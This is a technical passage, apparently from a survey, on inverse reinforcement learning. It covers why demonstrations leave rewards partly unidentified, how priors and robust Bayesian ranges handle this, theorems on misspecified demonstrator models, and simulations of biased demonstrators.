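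With 64 states and four actions, a reward has 256 entries. The demonstrations determine 192 differences between action values, which leaves 64 numbers free, one for each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the resulting likelihood as flat along a subspace of rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes every compatible reward as the scaled logarithm of the policy plus a shaping term. With no shaping term, the commuter's reward would be −0.31 for the canal path and −1.31 for the road, and nothing later in the walk would matter to her.

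Restricting the reward to states, as Ramachandran and Amir did, removes much of this freedom. A shaping term can then remain only if it takes the same value for every action in a given state, and Kang notes that the transitions determine whether any non-constant term can do this. Suppose each move on a chessboard leads to a neighbouring square of the other colour. One can then add any amount to the reward of all the black squares and a different amount to that of all the white ones without favouring any path, because every path alternates between the colours. If the demonstrator can also stay put, only a constant can be added.

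The restriction is an assumption about what people value. An analyst who allows rewards only for places must attribute the commuter's preference to the café, even if the commuter actually likes the canal path.

### Unknown scale and unvisited states

If β is unknown, the demonstrations determine only its product with the reward, so the overall scale is free as well.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, in addition to any shaping, the reward can change freely in states the demonstrator never visits. In theory, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator eventually tries every available action, so only unreachable states stay unvisited forever. In practice, reaching some states can take a very long time. At β = 5, for example, the demonstrator picks an action whose value is 2 lower than the best action's about once in 22,000 choices.

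If a demonstrator avoids a place, we can infer an upper bound on its value, but little about how far below that bound the value lies. Suppose a cleaner with β = 1 passes an open door 1,000 times and never goes in. If the reward for going in were 10 lower than for walking past, the probability of her never going in would be 96%. If it were 1,000 lower, the probability would be practically 100%. The record rules out the possibility that she likes the room, but it changes the odds between a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 1,000 by less than 5%. The posterior estimate of how bad the room is therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

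The log-likelihood has zero curvature along an unidentified direction and close to zero along a barely identified one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight errors in the inferred reward by the curvature of a closely related loss function, and prove that the squared weighted error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trajectories. Errors along a flat direction get zero weight, so the guarantee holds even if the error in the commuter's reward for the café is arbitrarily large.

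### What Bayes' rule does along a flat direction

Write $\varphi$ for everything that unlimited demonstrations would determine, which here means the demonstrator's policy. The posterior then splits into two parts:

$$P(R\mid D)=\int P(R\mid\varphi)\,P(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi.$$

The demonstrations update $P(\varphi\mid D)$. The other factor, $P(R\mid\varphi)$, comes from the prior and does not change with the data, because all rewards with the same $\varphi$ have the same likelihood. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but some quantities have identical prior and posterior distributions.

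A small example shows how much the unrevised part can contribute. A demonstrator chooses between two options with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and unlimited data show that $r_1-r_2=1$. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing in her behaviour. If the priors are independent and normal with mean 0, variance 1 for $r_1$ and variance $v$ for $r_2$, the posterior for $r_1$ is normal with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{1+v},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{v}{1+v}.$$

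With $v=1$, $r_1$ has posterior mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. With $v=0.01$, it has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10. The second standard deviation is about seven times smaller only because the prior assumes that $r_2$ is close to zero. The choice of $v$ can also change a decision. Suppose fetching the first option carries a penalty of 0.7 in the same units, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant should then fetch the option only if $v=0.01$.

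A posterior can be narrower than its prior even for a quantity that the demonstrations do not identify, such as $r_1+r_2$. When $v=1$, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41 both before and after the data. When $v=0.01$, its posterior mean is 0.98 and its standard deviation falls from 1.00 to 0.20. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains that data can inform an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one. Under the prior with $v=0.01$, almost any difference between the two rewards must come from $r_1$, which links the sum to the difference.

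If that link is wrong, calibration is very poor. Suppose demonstrators' rewards follow the prior with $v=1$, while the analyst uses $v=0.01$. Among demonstrators whose difference is 1, her 90% intervals for $r_1$ contain the true value only 14% of the time. She could not detect the mistake from more choices by the same person. From many people's data, she could learn that the differences vary more than she expected, but not whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ accounts for the extra variation.

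Even with a correct prior, a credible interval can fail to cover rewards that fit the data perfectly. Suppose the analyst also knows that both rewards lie between −2 and 2. Then $r_1$ can be anywhere from −1 to 2. In large samples the posterior is approximately the prior restricted to this identified set. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) extends this result to methods without a full likelihood. With standard normal priors truncated at the bounds, the 90% credible interval runs from −0.57 to 1.57. It excludes $r_1=1.8$, which fits the data perfectly when $r_2=0.8$.

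*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) showed that this is general. In large samples, credible sets made up of the most probable values exclude parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges. As data accumulate, coverage at each fixed truth approaches 90% for an identified reward, but here it approaches either 0% or 100%. The interval always contains the true value for a demonstrator with $r_1=1$ but misses it for one with $r_1=1.8$, however long the analyst watches her. Coverage averaged over demonstrators drawn from the prior is still 90%, so the posterior is calibrated in the Bayesian sense even though the interval is certain to miss the true value for some demonstrators.

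### When the ambiguity changes a prediction

As long as the environment stays the same, shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the best policy and the differences in value between policies do not change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that an analyst can compute these differences by using the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy in place of the reward. Regret is a difference between two policy values, so the demonstrations identify it too. An analyst can therefore have a wide posterior over rewards and still know a given policy's regret almost exactly.

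Some applications need only the part of the reward that demonstrations can identify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Travellers who follow its advice mostly use the same road network as those who supplied the data, so it matters little how the model divides a route's appeal between the road and what lies along it.

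Some predictions about changed conditions are also safe. van der Laan and colleagues show that the demonstrations identify how a soft-optimal agent would behave, and how much its value would change, if some options disappeared, as when a platform withdraws a product or a hospital stops offering certain treatments. If the commuter sometimes takes a bus and the canal path closes, the analyst can predict how she will divide her trips between the bus and the road. The analyst can also predict the effect of a fee that can be expressed in units of reward, because adding the same fee to two candidate rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged.

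A change in the dynamics is another matter, and so is a change in the discount factor. Suppose the café moves from the canal to the road. The commuter's choices then depend on how her reward of 1 divides between the path and the café:

| Reward for the path | Reward for the café | Takes the canal path before the move | Takes it after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
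| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

With independent standard normal priors on the two rewards, the posterior for the path's advantage after the move has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41, the same as in the prior, so the analyst correctly reports that she doesn't know. If she instead gives the café a prior variance of 0.01, she becomes more than 99.999% sure that the canal path will still be the better route. A colleague who gives the path the variance of 0.01 instead becomes equally sure of the opposite. They have the same data and the same correct demonstrator model, and neither has made a computational error.

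Many analysts avoid the ambiguity by fixing part of the reward in advance. Economists, according to Kang, usually choose one anchor action in each state and set its reward to a known value such as zero. In a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor action is replacement, whose cost is part of the specification. Fixing the anchor makes every other reward identifiable. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent.

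That description is accurate for the original environment, but under new dynamics the normalization becomes an assumption about preferences. At the café, the commuter's only action is to walk on to work, so the rule sets the café's reward to zero and predicts that she will keep to the canal. Fixing a reward gives it a prior variance of zero. Setting $r_2=0$ in the earlier example would give $r_1=1$ with no uncertainty. van der Laan and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to choose the normalization, for example where doing nothing plausibly has no immediate reward.

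Economists often estimate preferences in order to make predictions about new conditions, so they can't avoid such predictions. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. The researchers inferred preferences from behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

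Watching the demonstrator in a second environment is better than assuming the answer. The commuter's choices determine the sum of the two rewards before the café moves and the difference afterwards, which together determine both rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under different transitions or different discount rates can identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the second environment fails to help if some shaping in the first environment and some shaping in the second produce the same altered reward, because that reward then fits both sets of data. If only the road changed, for example, the commuter's choices would still not separate the reward for the path from the reward for the café.

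### Reporting a range over priors

An analyst with no good reason to prefer one split over another need not choose one. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep a single prior for the identified part $\varphi$ and allow every possible prior for the rest. Applying Bayes' rule to each prior gives a class of posteriors. The analyst reports the lowest and highest probability of a statement under these posteriors, the range of their means, and a robust credible region that has at least, say, 90% probability under all of them.

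In the bounded example, the probability that $r_1$ exceeds $r_2$ is 1 under every prior in the class, while the probability that $r_1$ is positive can be anything from 0 to 1. The report thus separates what the demonstrations establish from what the prior adds. The 2020 working paper also proposes a measure of the prior's contribution, namely the fraction by which a single prior narrows the robust region:

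| Prior for the two rewards, both between −2 and 2 | 90% interval for $r_1$ | Narrowing due to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| All priors in the class | −1 to 2 | 0% |
| Independent and uniform | −0.85 to 1.85 | 10% |
| Independent normals, both with variance 1 | −0.57 to 1.57 | 29% |
| Independent normals, $r_2$ with variance 0.01 | 0.83 to 1.15 | 89% |

The intervals in the table assume unlimited data. With finite data, the analyst draws samples of $\varphi$ from its posterior and finds the smallest and largest compatible values of $r_1$ for each. The average of the smallest values and the average of the largest values are the ends of the range of posterior means. The robust region is the shortest interval that contains 90% of the sampled identified sets. After 1,000 choices at β = 1, it runs from about −1.09 to 2. For a full reward function with known limits on each entry, the analyst can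 find the smallest and largest values by linear programming, because shaping changes the reward linearly. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under regularity conditions, the region has the correct large-sample coverage of the whole identified set when that set is convex, so the coverage also holds for unusual demonstrators.

Their application suggests that a single prior can hide a lot of uncertainty. They studied how economic output responds to a change in monetary policy under combinations of assumptions common in that literature, and every 90% robust region they reported contained zero. When the assumptions concerned only the signs of certain responses, the standard Bayesian answer depended largely on the choice of prior. They also cite Baumeister and Hamilton's warning that a supposedly uninformative prior in these models can produce misleadingly precise results. Independent normal priors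 on every entry of a reward function carry a similar risk. Given unlimited data, their posterior mean is the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares, and there is no psychological reason to expect a demonstrator to have that reward.

Many Bayesians see nothing wrong with letting the prior determine what the data cannot. Florens and Simoni quote Lindley's view that lack of identification causes "no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach, since a proper prior always gives a proper posterior. People know things about preferences that a record of walks cannot show. For example, nobody believes the café is worth 1,000 to the commuter and the path −999, yet the robust range includes that possibility unless the analyst sets limits that exclude it, and those limits are also prior information. Without limits, the range for the café's reward is the whole number line. A cautious system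 that planned for the worst case in that range could never decide whether to send her past the café.

Jiang adds that a prior can be the posterior from other data. If the commuter has told a survey how much she would pay for a coffee on the way to work, discarding her answer because it isn't a demonstration would lose the evidence that separates the café's reward from the path's. This reply is convincing when the analyst can say where the prior came from, but it doesn't justify a variance of 0.01 chosen because it made the sampler converge. Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether to use one prior or many, and recommend reporting both results.

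Partial prior knowledge can be hard to combine with the robust approach. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) considers an official who must approve or reject a policy. The policy's effect in a trial population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect in her own population lies within 1 of that. She considers every prior that fits these facts and makes the average effect in her own population zero, so approving has an expected value of zero under each of them. A trial then reports the sign of the effect in the trial population, and is correct with probability 90%. Suppose she must either approve or reject regardless of the report, and takes the worst prior separately for each report. Approving then has an expected loss of 2.4 after an unfavourable report and an expected gain of 0.8 after a favourable one. The two reports are equally likely, so approving has an average loss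 of 0.8, and she rejects a policy that she would be indifferent to without the trial.

The worst cases after the two reports use different priors, which together imply a negative average effect, contrary to what she believes. Lim proves that this inconsistency cannot arise with Giacomini and Kitagawa's full class of priors, which leaves beliefs within each identified set unrestricted. It can arise once the analyst adds a belief that links different identified sets, such as a fixed average reward for cafés across all commuters. In that case, Lim advises choosing the whole decision rule in advance, judging it against one prior at a time, rather than finding a new worst case after each observation.

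## Theorems on how far the inferred reward can go wrong

Two groups have proved theorems about how far the pseudo-true reward can lie from the true one when the demonstrator model is wrong. The theorems are compatible, though the groups' conclusions look opposite. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate conclude that even slight mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude that better models of people generally give better rewards. Much of the difference comes from how each group treats the reward directions that demonstrations cannot identify.

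### Mistakes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a demonstrator model as a function from rewards to policies. The observer assumes the function $f$, but the demonstrator follows $g$. With unlimited data, the observer learns the demonstrator's policy $g(R^*)$ exactly, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and infers a reward $R_h$ that satisfies $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$ for every $R^*$ and every $R_h$ that satisfies this equation. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, and that the observer would recover an equivalent reward if $f$ were right.

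The theorems use two kinds of equivalence between rewards. Under the weaker kind, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger kind, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a planner cannot find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by a positive factor, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average reward.

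A lemma then characterizes the harmless mistakes. If $f$ recovers an equivalent reward when it is right, it is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward into an equivalent one, which means the demonstrator must behave as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. When equivalent rewards are those that rank policies the same way, the only such transformation that changes behaviour under the Boltzmann model is rescaling, which amounts to changing β. The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to a wrong β and to no other mistake in this case.

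The true β must also be the same in every state. The driver who picks routes in a hurry but brakes attentively violates this condition, so the observer infers that she prefers a slow, smooth trip to a fast, rough one, when she actually prefers the fast one. A fast, smooth trip is still best under both the inferred and the true reward.

That agreement is an instance of a more general theorem. The Boltzmann model recovers the correct optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability and whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The model is flexible enough that some reward reproduces any such demonstrator's policy perfectly, and the optimal actions for that reward are the ones the demonstrator takes most often. Alice, who puts off her tedious task until the last day, fails the condition because on most days she waits when she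 should not.

| Assumed demonstrator | Mistakes tolerated if only optimal policies matter | Mistakes tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the most frequent actions are the optimal ones | A wrong β |
| Soft-optimal (values randomness as well as reward) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes these results as showing that a wrong demonstrator model almost always produces an incorrect reward. This summary is fair for the ranking of policies, but too strong if the observer only needs the optimal policy in the original environment.

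### A slightly wrong discount factor

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, so equivalence cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards. The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor guide to how they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are numerically close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

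Their measure, a STARC metric, replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, then rescales the result to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their rescaled versions. This distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, where regret is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

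One theorem applies to any environment where actions affect what happens next. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, no standard demonstrator model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

Suppose someone can go straight home from work, for a reward of 0, or stop at a gym first. The stop has reward $a$ and the journey home from the gym has reward $b$. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, she stops 73% of the time, so $a+0.99b=1$. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes $a+0.95b=1$. One reward that fits this equation is $a=48.5$ and $b=-50$. Under her actual discount factor, this reward makes the stop worth 48.5 − 49.5 = −1, so a planner that combines it with the correct discount factor would skip the gym.

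If the observer had assumed 0.98, the same reversal would require $a=197$ and $b=-200$. Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of rewards, so even the smallest error in the discount factor allows a reversal. When the discount factor is slightly wrong, changing the reward in an unidentified direction can affect decisions, and a large enough change can outweigh everything else.

A reasonable prior makes such rewards improbable. With independent standard normal priors on $a$ and $b$ and unlimited data, the observer's posterior for the value of the stop under the correct discount factor has mean 1.02 and standard deviation 0.03, while the true value is 1. A planner that keeps using a discount factor of 0.95 would also stop at the gym, because the mistake in planning cancels the mistake in inference. This cancellation does not enter the theorem, which compares the true and inferred rewards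 under a single discount factor.

A wrong model of the environment has a similar effect if rewards can depend on outcomes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so a demonstrator on that floor behaves the same way under both. On a dry floor, where the step always goes straight, the first reward encourages the step and the second discourages it.

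Restricting the candidate rewards can remove these problems, as long as the true reward is still a candidate. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

### Demonstrators who hardly care

Another theorem applies to any demonstrator model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. Under such a model, an arbitrarily small change in the demonstrator's policy, whatever its cause, can make the inferred reward rank policies in nearly the opposite order.

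The proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent. At β = 1, someone who prefers left by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers right by 0.01 chooses left 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the proof establishes the problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Acting on the reversed preference would also lower the demonstrator's reward by only 0.01.

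The 2024 paper extends the theorem to rewards of any fixed overall size. The extension holds because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, so an agent with that reward can be just as indifferent. If the reward instead has a fixed size after the observer removes everything that doesn't affect behaviour, the Boltzmann rule maps a closed, bounded set of rewards continuously and one-to-one onto policies. The inverse of such a map is also continuous, so small enough changes in the policy cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

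### An adversarial demonstrator

Hong and colleagues estimate the reward by maximum likelihood, which gives a single best-fitting parameter $\tilde\theta$ instead of a posterior. They begin with a pessimistic result for problems with continuous actions. In their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so she wants small numbers if θ is near 0 and large ones if it is near 1. The observer assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This is correct except when θ is below 0.001, in which case she picks numbers in one tiny interval a billion times as often as the model predicts.

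Suppose the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide and centred on 0.99. When θ is near 0, the demonstrator picks a number in the interval about 0.06% of the time, and the KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is only about 0.012. But if the observer sees a single choice and it falls in the interval, the best-fitting θ is close to 1.

The general theorem is proved the same way. For any data set and assumed model, the proof constructs a demonstrator who favours tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Narrowing the intervals brings the KL divergence as close to zero as desired, while the reward error stays large. The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. In general, the fraction should be a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never further than half the range from the truth, so its squared error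 is at most a quarter of the range squared.

The theorem requires every observed action to be the demonstrator's most probable one, in order to rule out unlucky data. This is a weak safeguard when actions are continuous, because the region around the peak of a probability density can contain almost no probability. In the example, the chance that two independent choices both fall in the interval is about one in three million. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice. A posterior would also have changed only modestly after the single choice, which favours θ near 1 over θ near 0 by only 2.7 to 1.

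### A bound that shrinks with the model's error

Their main theorem is more encouraging. It assumes strong log-concavity: as a function of the reward parameters, the log-probability of every action curves downward at a rate of at least $c>0$ in every direction. If $\pi^*$ is the true demonstrator model and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big).$$

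The left side is an average over data sets and the right side an average over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the estimate $\tilde\theta$ is the pseudo-true value, where $K$ is smallest. The divergence on the right of the bound is $K(\theta^*)$. Strong log-concavity gives $K$ curvature of at least $c$, so $K(\theta^*)$ exceeds $K(\tilde\theta)$ by at least $\frac c2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. Since $K(\tilde\theta)$ cannot be negative, the bound follows.

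The bound leaves out the sampling error that comes with limited data. When the demonstrator model is correct, the bound is zero, but an estimate from 20 choices still varies from sample to sample. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by defining $\theta^*$ as the best fit to the same data under the true demonstrator model. The theorem therefore limits only the error caused by the wrong model, and an analyst has to account for sampling error separately.

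The constant $c$ can make a large difference. In a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the log-likelihood flattens when one option is much better, so $c$ depends on how extreme the candidate rewards are. Suppose the demonstrator has β = 1, the true difference in reward is 1, and the candidates range from −2 to 2.

| Assumed β | KL divergence at the true reward | $c$ | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
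|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.0011 | 37 | 0.8 |

The bound is informative for the mildest mistake but not at β = 5, where it allows an error of 37 even though no two candidates are more than 4 apart.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when the demonstrator has a different discount factor or misunderstands how the environment works. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are again large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, too large to be useful.

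Strong log-concavity can fail in simple problems. Roughly, it requires that once an action stops being optimal as a reward parameter rises, it does not become optimal again at higher values. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up from the centre is optimal when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

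Hong and colleagues tested experimentally whether small errors in the demonstrator model cause only small errors in the inferred reward when the demonstrator's biases are natural. In three gridworlds, the agent can head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and may fall into lava on the way. The observer must infer the reward for the goal, which is 3. Some simulated demonstrators underestimate the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and others discount the future too heavily. The experiments computed the demonstrators' behaviour exactly, without sampling. The reward error grew at most linearly with the KL divergence and was small whenever the divergence was small.

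The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from simulated demonstrators who either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. Each data set contained 10,000 observations.

The last experiment used games from ten people to train a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then assumed a series of demonstrator models, from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

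These results are evidence that ordinary human biases do not resemble the adversarial construction. But every experiment had only one unknown number, chosen so that behaviour would reveal it, so there were no unidentified directions. The human experiment also improved the model by mixing in the correct answer. A researcher who adds one realistic bias to a model but leaves out another may not move it toward the truth as directly.

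### Why the conclusions differ

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Difference in how rewards rank policies | Squared distance between parameters |
| Kind of guarantee | For every true reward and every matching estimate | Average over data sets at the true reward |
| Unidentified directions | Allowed, with no limit on size | Excluded by assumption |
| Wrong β | Harmless | Counts as an error |
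| Slightly wrong discount factor | No useful guarantee | Error limited in proportion to the mistake |

The gym example shows how much unidentified directions matter. Suppose the observer knows that the stop is worth 0, and only the reward for the journey home is unknown. Its true value is then 1.01, and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers 1.05. When both rewards are unknown, the log-likelihood is flat along a line of candidates, so no positive $c$ exists and the bound of Hong and colleagues does not apply. The reversal that Skalse and Abate warn about lies far along that line.

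Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable because they regard ambiguity as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, that parameter distance can be misleading, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because the observer may not know where the reward will be used, and some environments would amplify any small disagreement. Skalse and Abate confirm that worry by showing that no standard model can guarantee good behaviour under new dynamics, even when the demonstrator model is right.

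Worst-case theorems are also hard to apply to a Bayesian observer, who considers some rewards much less likely than others. Skalse and Abate sketch a remedy that uses a set of rewards containing the true one with probability, say, 95%, and assumes that the observer always picks a reward from this set when one fits. If the model is robust within the set, the error is small with probability at least 95%. They leave open which realistic priors would make this work.

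Another approach is to remove the ambiguity with demonstrations from several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator who behaves as if she had a reward close to her true one. The learned reward transfers to new environments as well as that nearby reward does, apart from the usual sampling error. This rules out extra amplification, but it assumes that the nearby reward exists, which a small difference in behaviour does not guarantee.

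### Small errors and narrow posteriors

Neither group computes a posterior, so their theorems bound the error without showing whether a posterior's stated uncertainty would have covered it. Most of Skalse and Abate's results in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describe the limit of infinite data, and they assume that large finite samples behave similarly. But a posterior's width depends directly on the amount of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives finite-sample bounds, but these cover estimation errors within the assumed model, whose reward may differ from the demonstrator's.

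A small error in β can still greatly reduce coverage. When the observer assumes β = 1.1 instead of 1, it infers a reward difference of 0.91 instead of 1. After 1,000 choices, the posterior standard deviation is 0.065 and the 95% intervals contain the true difference 71% of the time. After 10,000 choices, they contain it less than 1% of the time.

The observer could restore at least 95% coverage by extending the interval by the bound of 0.13 at each end. To calculate that bound, she needs to know how far the demonstrator's behaviour departs from the model at the true reward. She cannot learn this from these choices, because the model fits them perfectly at 0.91. She would have to study people whose goals she already knows, such as players she has told where to land, and assume that they depart from the model in the same way when she does not know their goals.

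## Simulations that compute the exact posterior under a wrong model

Simulations can measure both the error in an inferred reward and the posterior's confidence in it. The experimenter chooses a true reward and gives a simulated demonstrator a known bias. An observer that assumes a different demonstrator model then updates on the behaviour. If the environment is small and there are only a few dozen candidate rewards, the observer can solve the planning problem for every candidate and apply Bayes' rule directly. Because the resulting posterior is exact, a systematic failure must come from the wrong model.

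Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give another reason to simulate, which is that experimenters cannot observe a real person's reward directly. To estimate it from behaviour, they would have to assume something about the person's biases, and they would not notice if that assumption was wrong.

### Biases built from the Bellman equation

The values that guide a perfectly rational agent satisfy the Bellman equation:

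$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

In the Bellman optimality equation, a state's value equals the value of the best action available there. Chan and colleagues create each bias by altering one part of this equation.

| Part altered | Bias | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | A weighted average that favours better actions |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Probabilities raised to a power, so that likely outcomes look nearly certain |
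| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Extra probability for good or for bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Logarithms of gains and losses, with a separate weight on losses |
| Sum of present and future | Extremal bias | The most intense moment counts instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia | A lower discount factor, or planning only a few steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Steep discounting of the near future, mild discounting of the far future |

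The simulations used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate rewards. The demonstrations were 3, 15 or 30 steps long. The measure was log loss, which is lower when the posterior gives the true reward a higher probability. A uniform belief over the 64 candidates has a log loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

An observer who treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 did very badly. In some cases, she would have scored better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping her prior.

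An average log loss above 4.16 also implies overconfidence. The entropy of an observer's posterior is the log loss she expects, so if her probabilities are right, her average log loss equals her average entropy. The entropy of a posterior over 64 candidates is at most 4.16, so an observer whose average loss is higher is more certain than she should be.

But log loss has no upper bound, so a few confident misses can dominate an average. Suppose a posterior gives the true reward a probability of 50% in nine cases out of ten, and a probability of $e^{-40}$ in the tenth. Its average log loss is 4.62, worse than the prior's, although most users would find it helpful nine times out of ten. Whether to skip the inference depends on how much harm a confident miss does.

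### A demonstrator who cannot see far ahead

Chan and colleagues illustrate the failure in a gridworld with a hole and two reward cells. Each cell's reward takes one of five values from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate reward functions. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer cell and walks to it. The observer assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Such a demonstrator would walk to the nearer cell only if it were worth about as much as the farther one or more, so the observer concludes that it is.

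A simplified version shows how fast the error grows. Suppose the near cell is worth 1, the far cell is worth 4, and the demonstrator walks to the near cell ten times. The observer assumes β = 1 and ignores discounting and the hole.

| After ten walks to the near cell | Boltzmann model | Correct model of myopia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true reward (4% before) | about 1 in 50 trillion | 5% |
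| Log loss (3.22 before) | 31.6 | 3.00 |
| Entropy (3.22 before) | 1.90 | 3.00 |

With the Boltzmann model, the observer is 94% sure that the near cell is worth at least 2 more than the far one, but it is actually worth 3 less. An observer who knows the demonstrator is myopic learns only that the near cell is worth something. She keeps her prior for the far cell, because the demonstrator never considered it.

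In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The same held when the demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead and the observer assumed a low discount factor, or when the demonstrator had a low discount factor and the observer assumed short planning. Either kind of myopia explains why the demonstrator passes up a distant reward, so his choice is no longer strong evidence that he doesn't value it.

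### Biased behaviour can be more informative

With a correct model, some biased demonstrators revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one. In the random environments, every type of bias except prospect bias had this effect at some strength, given enough data. Optimism gave the best results. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative strength, so the finding shows that a bias of the right strength helps but does not establish whether people's biases have that strength.

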